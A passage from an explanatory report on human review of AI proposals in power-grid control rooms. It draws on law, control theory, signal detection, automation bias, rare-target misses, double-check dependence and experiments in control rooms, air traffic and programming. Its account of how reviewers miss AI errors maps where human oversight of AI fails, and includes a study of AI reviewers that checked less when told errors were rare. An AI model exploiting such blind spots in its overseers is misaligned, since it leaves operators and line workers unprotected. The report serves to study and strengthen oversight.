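The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in its September 2026 report that meaningful review also requires independence. Crick quotes the committee as saying that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that the system's output has not already shaped. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the committee wants Parliament to strengthen the data protection safeguards and pass a dedicated AI bill. These are recommendations, and Privacy International's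 *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

#### What carries over to a switching action

These tests would rarely apply to a switching action, which usually involves no personal data and no decision about an identifiable person, but most of their content still makes sense there. A reviewer needs competence and the power to change the outcome as much for a breaker as for a loan. The regulator's point about job candidates also carries over: if operators look only at the proposals that software flags as doubtful, nobody has reviewed the rest, and the engineers who set up the AI do not count as reviewers of its actions. FirstEnergy's operators failed the committee's independence condition when they trusted a screen that showed no alarms over phone calls reporting trouble.

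The SCHUFA reasoning about lenders who always follow the score is harder to apply to operators who approve nearly every proposal, because nearly every proposal may be correct. In the example control room, 99% of proposals are correct, so a perfect reviewer would approve about 238 of the 240 in a shift, while a reviewer who never looks would approve all 240. A regulator could not tell them apart by approval rate and would have to find out what happened to the two or three wrong proposals.

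Data protection law also relies on remedies that infrastructure lacks. A rejected borrower can ask the bank to reverse its decision, but nobody can undo an electric shock. Grid decisions are easier to review in one respect, because a power-flow calculation can show whether an action will overload a line, whereas people may never agree on who deserved a job.

### Theories of human control

Philosophers came to the subject largely through autonomous weapons. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes "meaningful human control" as an attempt to bridge responsibility gaps, cases where a machine causes harm and it is unclear who should be held responsible. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

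Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. In a control room, one such reason is that a crew is working on a line. An AI without access to work permits cannot respond to that reason, even if it relieves overloads sensibly. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its effects. An operator who does not know that the AI lacks access to the permits is a poor candidate for that role.

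Neither condition requires human approval. A protective relay, which disconnects a short-circuited line in a fraction of a second, arguably meets both, since it responds to the danger its engineers had in mind and they can answer for how they set it. An operator who clicks through a queue of proposals may meet neither. This is a problem for anyone drafting a law. An inspector can easily verify an approval, but to verify tracking they would have to establish which reasons a machine-learning system responds to, and it is far from obvious how they would do that.

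In a 2024 paper that draws on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, Sarah Sterz and colleagues focus on the overseer. They say she needs causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access (knowledge of the relevant parts of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first two roughly correspond to authority, information and competence. Self-control matters because a reviewer may know exactly what to check but be too exhausted to do it in the eleventh hour of a shift. An operator whose aim is to clear the queue before she goes home lacks fitting intentions, possibly because of her employer's targets.

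Gaube and colleagues build on this work with a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. This standard is harder to meet than a list of conditions, since a reviewer could have everything she needs and still miss most errors. For practical use, they break the task into five preconditions, three for noticing a problem and two for acting on it.

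#### One switching approval

Suppose the AI proposes to close a breaker and return line 7 to service, because the line next to it is close to its limit. The maintenance schedule lists the work on line 7 as finished. But a crew went back this morning to replace a faulty clamp, and the permit for that job is in a separate system. If the operator approves the proposal, she may kill someone. The preconditions of Gaube and colleagues apply as follows:

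| Precondition | What it means for this approval |
|---|---|
| The information is available | The permit exists, but the AI's screen does not display it |
| The reviewer detects it | She finds it only if she opens the permit system or the crew calls |
| She interprets it correctly | She must realise that the equipment number on the permit belongs to line 7 |
| She is able to act | She has the authority to reject the proposal, the skill to find another way to relieve the neighbouring line, and the willingness to hold things up |
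| The intervention is feasible | A power plant can reduce its output to relieve the line, but needs ten minutes to do so |

The operator stops the error only if the condition in every row is met. A course that encourages staff to challenge the AI helps with the fourth row but not the first, where this approval is most likely to fail. Displaying open permits beside each proposal would probably do more to protect the crew than encouragement would.

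Even a correct rejection leaves the fault in place, and the AI may make the same proposal the next time a crew returns to a job. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish the person who reviews actions in real time from those who watch for patterns and can get the system redesigned. The operator in this example can review actions, but she cannot connect the permit database to the AI. Somebody else has to learn of her rejection and make that connection.

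### The case against approval rules, and a reply

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring human review can itself do harm. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they give people a task that the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. In his view, the policies still reassure people, so an agency can point to its reviewer instead of defending a flawed system, and attention moves away from whether the agency should use the system at all.

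Few regulators would accept a control-room AI that makes 2.4 dangerous switching errors per shift. The same AI sounds acceptable if a qualified operator approves each action, even though nobody has measured how many of the errors the operator stops. If she stops half, an average of 1.2 errors per shift still get through. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how a company can keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to scrutinise the AI's recommendations.

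Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that its use is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and the public could object. His case is weaker against review that has been tested. If measurements show that operators catch most errors and rarely block good proposals, the reassurance that review provides is justified.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human operator is blamed for an accident despite having had little control over what went wrong. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technological system. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air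 France flight 447.

The 2003 blackout fits the idea only in part. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, called FirstEnergy's operators "complicit" because they did not recognise that their alarms had failed. That seems harsh, since the software gave no warning and their IT colleagues did not tell them. But for about an hour and a half they had received a series of worried calls and no alarms. The US-Canada task force spread responsibility much more widely, citing untrimmed trees, poor understanding of the system and weak support from the regional coordinator.

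An approval step makes the crumple zone more likely, because it produces a signature. If the operator approves the line 7 proposal at three in the morning, the log shows her name, the time and the word "approved", but not the 19 other proposals from that hour or the permit that never appeared on her screen. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements like this, which make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

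A named approver can be worth having even if she catches few errors, because she is accountable for the decision. Without one, a grid company can blame its AI supplier, the supplier can blame the company's data, and an injured worker's family may find nobody who has to answer. Having to sign also gives the approver a reason to look at the decision and a chance to refuse it. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, whose 2023 work Crick summarises, point out that people in such systems serve several purposes, including correcting mistakes and providing accountability.

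Records also matter, as the blackout shows. Investigators used control room logs and telephone transcripts to reconstruct the afternoon almost minute by minute. One operator's log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. A time-stamped approval log would have shown whether someone in the room had known about the loss from the start.

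This reply holds up against Green and Elish only if accountability reaches the people who set the conditions of the review. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether a person's presence in automated decision-making implies accountability or is largely symbolic. In a control room, that depends a good deal on what the company records. If the log also shows what was on the screen, how long the operator spent and how many proposals were waiting, it can be used as evidence against the managers who gave her 20 proposals an hour as well as against her.

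## How a reviewer catches or misses an error

An operator who reviews a switching proposal can err by accepting a wrong proposal or by rejecting a correct one. Unless her information or skill improves, she can usually make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off with two quantities, the operator's sensitivity and her decision threshold.

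### Sensitivity and threshold

The operator feels some degree of suspicion about each proposal. Wrong proposals arouse more suspicion on average, perhaps because a predicted load looks too high. But some correct proposals look odd and some wrong ones look routine, so the two groups overlap in how much suspicion they arouse. The operator rejects a proposal when her suspicion exceeds a certain level, called her threshold.

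Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups: the average suspicion for wrong proposals minus the average for correct ones, in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′ ("d prime"). Two observable rates are enough to calculate it. One is the detection rate, and the other is the false rejection rate, the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

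d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve.

Suppose the operator in the hypothetical control room rejects 70% of the wrong proposals and 5% of the correct ones. The z values for these rates are 0.524 and −1.645, so d′, their difference, is about 2.17.

In an average shift, the reviewer rejects 1.7 of the 2.4 wrong proposals and approves the other 0.7. She also rejects about 12 of the 238 correct ones, so only one in eight of her nearly 14 rejections is right.

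This share is low because correct proposals outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so it doesn't mean that she has poor judgement. Wrongly rejecting even 5% of the correct proposals produces more rejections than rejecting every wrong one would. If 10% of the proposals were wrong and her two rates stayed the same, about six in ten of her rejections would be right.

Her review reduces the share of wrong actions among those carried out from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300, but at least one wrong action still gets through in roughly half of all shifts. With two shifts a day, about 525 wrong actions go ahead each year, compared with about 1,750 without review.

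Her supervisor, though, sees seven needless delays for every useful rejection, which gives the operator a reason to become less suspicious. The table shows what happens if she moves her threshold while her sensitivity stays at 2.17.

| How readily she rejects | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Wrong proposals that pass per shift | Correct proposals refused per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
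| Rarely | 44% | 1% | 1.35 | 2 |
| As in the example | 70% | 5% | 0.72 | 12 |
| Readily | 90% | 19% | 0.24 | 45 |
| Very readily | 95% | 30% | 0.12 | 71 |

If management persuades the reviewer to cut her false rejections from 12 to 2 a shift, she approves nearly twice as many wrong proposals. If she instead tries to catch 90% of the wrong proposals, she rejects 45 good ones.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. According to the theory, the reviewer should reject a proposal when the evidence is at least a certain number of times as likely to appear with a wrong proposal as with a correct one. That number is the ratio of correct to wrong proposals (here 99), multiplied by the harm of a false rejection and divided by the harm of a miss. The threshold that gives the 70% and 5% in the example minimizes total harm if a miss does about 29 times as much harm as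 a false rejection.

For an action that could kill a line worker, a ratio of 29 seems far too low. If missing a wrong proposal is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a correct one, the best threshold catches 98% of the wrong proposals but refuses about half of the correct ones. The operator then makes many of the switching decisions herself, and the AI saves little work.

Raising the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) can improve both rates at once. For example, if seeing the repair crews' work permits beside each proposal raised her d′ to 3, she could catch 91% of the wrong proposals and still refuse only 5% of the correct ones. Much of what happens in a real control room tends to lower sensitivity instead.

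### Trust in a machine that is usually right

People watch a machine less closely once they trust it. Psychologists call this complacency and distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine's advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and proposes a common explanation based on attention. It found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

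An operator in a grid control room reviews the AI's proposals while also answering calls from substations, dealing with alarms and arranging repairs. A test in which operators only review proposals would therefore probably overstate how many errors they catch at work.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first automation failure after a long run of correct performance. They distinguished incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, which exposes complacency. A switching AI that proposes energising a line under repair gives incorrect advice. When an outage tool like CAISO's passes a faulty request without a flag, the advice is missing.

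People are less likely to question automation that they perceive as at least 70% reliable, according to 2007 research cited in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety. This figure is second-hand and comes from health care, so it may not apply exactly to critical infrastructure, but an AI that is right 99% of the time is far above it.

Some of this trust is reasonable. If the AI is right in 99 cases out of 100, its recommendation is good evidence, and an operator who ignored it would make worse decisions. But she is more likely to miss an error if she treats the recommendation as a reason not to look at the permits or run the power-flow calculation. Her threshold for rejecting the proposal rises because she expects it to be correct, and her sensitivity falls because she has collected less evidence.

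### Long watches and rare errors

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and to respond whenever it made a double step. They began missing noticeably more of the double steps within the first half-hour of a two-hour session.

Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* describes a similar decline in nuclear control rooms. An operator is most likely to notice an abnormal reading that triggers no alarm during her first check of the displays, when she scans most actively. Detection then falls quickly and levels off at a low rate because of fatigue and the expectation that nothing is wrong. Swain and Guttmann used an exponential curve for this decline partly because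 it was convenient. Much of the handbook rests on their judgement where data were lacking.

Mackworth's task resembles supervisory monitoring more than prior approval. Having to answer a proposal every three minutes probably keeps an operator more alert than watching a dial would. But a wrong proposal arrives only about once every five hours, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are actively searching.

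*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) established this effect in the laboratory, with knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms as motivating examples. In later data from a luggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, drew on millions of trials and noted that particular signs of cancer can be much rarer than cancer itself.

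The same is true of switching errors. In the example, one proposal in 100 is wrong, but perhaps only one in 1,000 would put voltage on a line where a crew is working. The operator would see such an error about once every four shifts. If she caught it as seldom as the players caught their rarest items, she would miss nearly three in four. Her average detection rate might still look respectable, because it would mostly reflect more common, less dangerous errors.

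Players of a game risk nothing when they miss a knife, and searching a picture differs from checking a power flow. The stakes are higher in breast cancer screening. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, in which a researcher describes this work, puts the miss rate there at around 20 or 30%. The researcher suggests that about half of those misses might occur because cancers are rare. He also warns that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so reminding themselves how important the task is does not remove it.

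Some of the laboratory misses occur only because participants press the wrong key in haste. Participants catch some of these mistakes when they can correct their last answer, so it is uncertain how much of the effect would remain in a careful four-minute review.

When targets are rare, people seem to stop looking sooner and demand more evidence before reporting one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people searching for rare targets typically report fewer of the real targets and raise fewer false alarms. This pattern fits a shifted threshold, as in the first row of the table above, combined with a shorter search. An operator affected this way would cause fewer needless delays, and so would look good to a supervisor who counts them.

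Telling people that a target is unlikely in a particular picture has a similar effect. In a control room, a label such as "98% confident" on a proposal might do the same. The label would be useful if the AI were less confident about its wrong proposals, and harmful if it were just as confident about them.

### Skills that fade

In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to take over when the automation fails. But the automation also does the routine work that people need to keep up their skills, so they have to intervene in the hardest situations with skills they have hardly used.

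An operator who approves AI proposals may lose the skill to correct them before she loses the skill to spot errors. For example, she may still recognise an overloaded line but no longer know a good way to relieve it. Rejecting a proposal then leaves her with a problem she can't solve, which makes accepting it more attractive. According to PSQH, people who trust their own decisions are less prone to automation bias, so if her confidence falls as her skill fades, she may rely on the AI more and therefore practise less.

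Relying on automation can also weaken a person's situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system, an early form of AI, helped participants. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than people who had done the task by hand. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching it being solved.

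Less automated arrangements reduced the loss. This is a reason to prefer prior approval to supervisory monitoring, because an operator who must decide on each action has more reason to follow the situation. The advantage disappears if she approves without thinking, since she is then as passive as someone who only monitors.

### Why a better AI can be harder to check

If engineers make the AI more reliable, the operator has more reason to trust it and gets less practice in finding errors. The engineers will probably fix the conspicuous errors first, so the ones that remain will look more like correct proposals. These effects can lower the operator's detection rate, although the total number of errors may still fall.

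Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, models how much checking is worthwhile as an AI improves. A worker searches an AI's draft for a defect. The chance of finding it within V minutes, if it is there, is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The worker weighs the time spent checking against the cost of letting a defect through. If the AI's error rate is q, the best checking time is

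V = κ ln(q/q†),

where q† is the error rate below which checking costs more than it saves. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold fall in the error rate removes the same number of minutes of checking, as long as the rate stays above q†.

The model can be applied to the control room. Suppose the 70% detection rate is what a four-minute review achieves. Then κ is about 3.3 minutes, and four minutes is the best checking time for an AI with a 1% error rate if q† is 0.3%. The operator would then adjust to better AI systems as follows:

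| AI's error rate | Wrong proposals per shift | Best checking time per proposal | Detection rate | Wrong proposals that pass per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 4 minutes | 70% | 0.72 |
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 1.7 minutes | 40% | 0.72 |
| 0.3% | 0.72 | None | 0% | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 0.24 | None | 0% | 0.24 |

When the AI's error rate falls by half, the same number of wrong actions pass, because the operator uses the whole improvement to save time. Fewer errors get through only once the error rate falls below 0.3%, and by then she has stopped checking.

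These figures depend on how much harm a missed error does. A q† of 0.3% implies that missing an error is worse than correcting it in time by the equivalent of only about 18 hours of work. That may be reasonable for a wrong figure in an office report, but it is very little for a switching error. If a missed error does more harm, the best review takes longer and is still worthwhile when the AI is much more reliable. The model also leaves out false rejections.

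More worryingly, if the operator believes that the AI errs in 0.1% of cases when the true rate is 1%, she stops checking and all 2.4 errors per shift get through. Her screen doesn't show the true rate. By Lijo's method, someone would have to check about 1,000 proposals thoroughly and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. That is more than four shifts' worth of proposals.

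The reviewers in the paper's experiment were AI systems, not humans. Each checked a short financial brief containing nine figures, and Lijo controlled how often the briefs contained an error. When the true rate was 30% and the reviewer knew it, no errors got through. When the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures, and errors remained in 22.5% of the briefs. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

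The model predicts that checking will decrease gradually as the error rate falls, but almost every reviewer checked either everything or nothing. The experiment used a single AI model given explicit costs, and Lijo points out that its results are not direct evidence about people. It does show that misplaced trust can do harm solely by reducing how much reviewers check, because these reviewers corrected every error that their lookups exposed.

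A more reliable AI is still usually the better choice. An AI with a 0.1% error rate and no review lets 0.24 wrong actions through per shift, a third as many as the original AI with a reviewer who catches 70% of errors. But this comparison assumes a constant error rate. Suppose the AI errs in 0.1% of cases in ordinary weather and in 5% during a severe winter storm, a condition rare in its training data. During the storm, the operator would receive one wrong proposal an hour, but may have stopped checking for errors after seeing only about one every four shifts.

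### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two operators each miss 30% of the wrong proposals, and their mistakes are independent. The second will catch 70% of what the first missed, so only 9% of the wrong proposals will get past both.

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this question for decades. Swain and Guttmann's handbook describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method for estimating how human errors contribute to accidents. In one example, a worker has to reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance and has a 1% chance of forgetting each. The chance of forgetting both is 1 in 10,000 if the mistakes are independent, but 1 in 100 if forgetting the first means he is certain to forget the second.

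THERP applies the same reasoning to a person who checks another's work. It divides dependence into five levels, from zero to complete. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the formulas. In each one, N is the chance that the second person would fail if the two were independent, and the result is the chance that she fails after the first person has failed. With N at 30%, they give the following results for the control room:

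| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss | Wrong proposals that pass per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 30% | 9% | 0.22 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 33.5% | 10% | 0.24 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 40% | 12% | 0.29 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 65% | 19.5% | 0.47 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% | 0.72 |

At high dependence, the second reviewer catches about a third of the errors the first misses, compared with 70% if the two were independent.

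These figures also assume that either reviewer can block an action alone. If independent reviewers each refuse 5% of correct proposals, together they refuse nearly 10%, or about 23 per shift instead of 12. A company might try to avoid these delays by blocking an action only when both reviewers object, but then they catch 49% of errors, fewer than one reviewer alone.

The formulas are less exact than they look. Yang and Park point out that their weights (5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high) never had a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising the weights when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

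Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from experiments in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. Dependence tended to be higher when both actions used the same area of the interface. The results are preliminary because each pair had only one or two cases in which both actions failed. They also concern successive actions by the same operator, so they are at best indirect evidence about two reviewers.

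#### Two people, one screen

The main reason to doubt the 9% figure is that some errors don't show on the screen. Suppose a fifth of the wrong proposals conflict with a work permit that the AI's display doesn't show, so nobody who relies on that display can detect them. If each reviewer misses one in eight of the other errors, her overall miss rate is again 30%. But two such reviewers together miss about 21%, which is worse than THERP's figure for high dependence. A third reviewer would lower this to slightly above 20%, and adding more could never bring it below 20%.

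Some errors may also be visible but hard for anyone to notice, so a second look tends to miss them too. The conference abstract *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that when participants searched the same displays twice, in one condition they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

The second review also depends on the first if the second reviewer knows what the first decided. *Double Check on Double Checks* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2019), which covers nurses checking each other's work, warns that any hint of the expected answer can lead the checker to confirm it. The checker may also defer to a more senior colleague, or feel less responsible because someone else is also checking. An operator who sees both the AI's proposal and a colleague's approval before starting her review has two such hints.

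Double checks in hospitals are rarely independent. In a 2021 study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, summarised by the consultancy Human Reliability (2024), nurses complied with a rule to double-check medications more than 90% of the time but made truly independent checks in only 1% of drug administrations. The researchers found no significant association between mandatory double checks and medication errors. Intensive care nurses in a later study described some of the practical obstacles, including a shortage of nearby colleagues, competing priorities and the complacency that comes with routine.

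Giving medicine differs from switching a power line, and the lack of an association doesn't prove that the checks were useless. But two operators at one console share the AI's display, work at the same time and usually know each other's decisions. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when people work close together in space and time. They call full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual", and advise analysts in doubt to choose the higher level of dependence. For such a pair, 19.5% is a more prudent planning figure than 9%, and it is still too low if the screen doesn't show the permits.

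## What experiments show about human review of AI

The 70% detection rate in the control room example is invented. To measure a real rate, researchers must know which AI outputs are wrong, usually because they planted the errors themselves. They then count how many wrong outputs and how many correct outputs people reject. Control-room experiments have mostly measured other things, such as speed and workload. The clearest detection figures come from programming and medicine, where reviewers in some tests missed more than half of the errors.

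### Simulated control rooms

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant, run by the EU-funded CISC project. In sessions of 15 to 18 minutes, 47 participants handled three faults, such as a failed pressure control on a methanol tank. Everyone had the recovery procedures on screen. About half also had an AI panel that named the likely cause, sometimes before any alarm sounded, and gave the exact controller value to enter. Participants who agreed with a suggestion acknowledged it and then carried it out by hand, which is close to prior approval.

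The group with AI reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the plant ended up in much the same state in both groups, and the group without AI scored higher on overall performance. The AI group also had lower situation awareness in the group comparison, but this result needs caution because it contradicts the increase reported in the paper's abstract. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI panel looked mostly at its suggestions and less at the procedures they would have needed to check them.

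This did little harm while the advice was good. The effect of bad advice is unknown, because the researchers treated the AI's suggested values as optimal and counted any departure from them as human error. An operator who rightly refused a wrong value would have scored badly. After a second critical alarm arrived, participants also found it harder to follow the suggestions precisely. A grid operator would face the same difficulty in a storm, when the proposals matter most.

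Most of the people in such experiments are not working operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a similar simulation with four groups of 23, one of them with AI support. The participants were chemical engineering master's students and some staff who knew the process. Abbas and colleagues summarise an earlier nuclear plant study in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%. Good advice evidently helps novices, but that result does not show how often they would reject bad advice.

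Researchers have also tested AI advice on grid tasks. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had operators solve contingency problems with and without a prototype recommender, and studied their performance, mental load and trust. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* draws on a single pilot participant, which can reveal a confusing screen but is too few to estimate how often operators catch errors.

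A larger European project, AI4REALNET, covers power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, its evaluation plan has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, and uses software agents that simulate failures and cyberattacks to test the AI's robustness. The protocols also assess operators' workload, trust and user experience. These measures are useful, but an operator who trusts a system and enjoys using it can still approve its mistakes.

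*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, a paper from the same project by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. The tool shows staff several options for relieving overloaded lines, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. All of its users took part in a user-experience study and rated it highly on almost every measure. Measuring errors would take a different kind of study, which would be harder to design because an operator choosing among five options can pick a poor one that isn't plainly wrong.

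*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experimental design with two phases. The AI is always right in one phase and right only 60% of the time in the other, where it fails under a specific condition that the participants don't know about. A real AI could fail in a similar way if it worked well until a winter storm arrived. But the 40% error rate is 40 times the 1% rate in the example control room, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones.

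### Air traffic controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic researchers have studied the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, a controller resolves the conflict, for instance by turning one of them. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst recorded how controllers resolved such conflicts by hand. They later showed the same controllers disguised versions of those conflicts with solutions that supposedly came from a machine, but some were the controller's own earlier solutions.

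Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) report in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* that 16 professional controllers accepted advice more often and responded to it faster when it matched their own style. Yet when the advice was their own solution, they still rejected it in 25% of cases. In the control room example, a 25% false rejection rate would mean refusing about 60 good proposals per shift instead of 12.

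One explanation is that controllers dislike advice from a machine, and another is that they don't always solve the same problem the same way. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested both explanations in 2015 with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller solved the same conflict four times by hand. Ten were fully consistent by at least one of four definitions, such as always turning one aircraft behind the other. The other four varied, and a controller who would choose differently next week may reject last week's choice without being prejudiced against machines. Some of the solutions treated as a controller's own were also averages of several attempts, not exact copies.

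In the second part of the study, the participants received advice on the same conflict. The researchers told them beforehand that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. The trainees accepted 26 of 36 suggestions. They accepted 14 of the 18 in their own style and 12 of the 18 in a colleague's style, but the difference was not statistically significant. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions. In some runs the researchers told them that the advice came from a human colleague, and in others that it came from automation.

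The acceptance rate of 19 out of 20 may not reflect good judgement, even though every suggestion was safe. Some controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one explained that he or she had "no reason to distrust" it. Westin and colleagues suspected an "accept all" strategy, but the test included no unsafe suggestions, so they could not measure the harm this strategy might cause.

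The same research group, Westin, Borst and colleagues, later used real machine-learning models in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, which reports simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The advice followed the individual controller's habits, the group's habits, or an optimised solution that ignored both. How well the advice matched the controller affected how readily the controller accepted it. Acceptance of the optimised solutions depended particularly on whether the AI aimed for the controller's preferred distance between aircraft. Here too the researchers varied the style of the advice and did not deliberately include dangerous suggestions. In the Italian simulation, controllers could change a suggestion but had no button to reject it.

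These results suggest that controllers judge a proposal partly by how closely it resembles what they would have done. This helps them catch errors that look unusual, but it is less useful when a wrong switching action looks identical to an earlier correct one.

An older experiment did test what happens when the tool fails. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave controllers an aid that warned of conflicts. It helped when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to find that conflict than when they had no aid. The aid failed by not giving a warning, as an outage tool would if it didn't flag a faulty request.

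### Programmers who missed silent defects

Programming is well suited to measuring error detection because an experimenter can plant a defect and check whether the finished code still contains it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code by itself. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

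Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was only slightly higher for the defects they caught, so an operator's stated confidence would probably reveal little about whether she has missed something.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 reviews got:

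| Stage of the review | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| The participant checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without a targeted check. Very few participants did nothing. The largest share of missed defects came from generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not.

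Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases (74%) where they had evidence that exposed it, and in 2 of the 36 cases where they didn't. Part of this gap probably reflects skill, since better programmers write better tests. But the gap also suggests that an operator gains more from the right evidence than from a general instruction to be careful. In five cases, though, the participant had the revealing result on the screen and didn't see what it meant.

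More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but fixing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't prove that more time would have helped them find the defects they missed.

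Halfway through, the participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checking, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. One participant had begun to suspect a trap. Learning of a failure seems a strong reason to look harder, but a grid operator who approves a harmless-looking error may never learn of it.

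The alertness may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. In the example control room, there are about 100 proposals between errors, so an effect that disappears after a single correct output would barely help the operator catch the next error.

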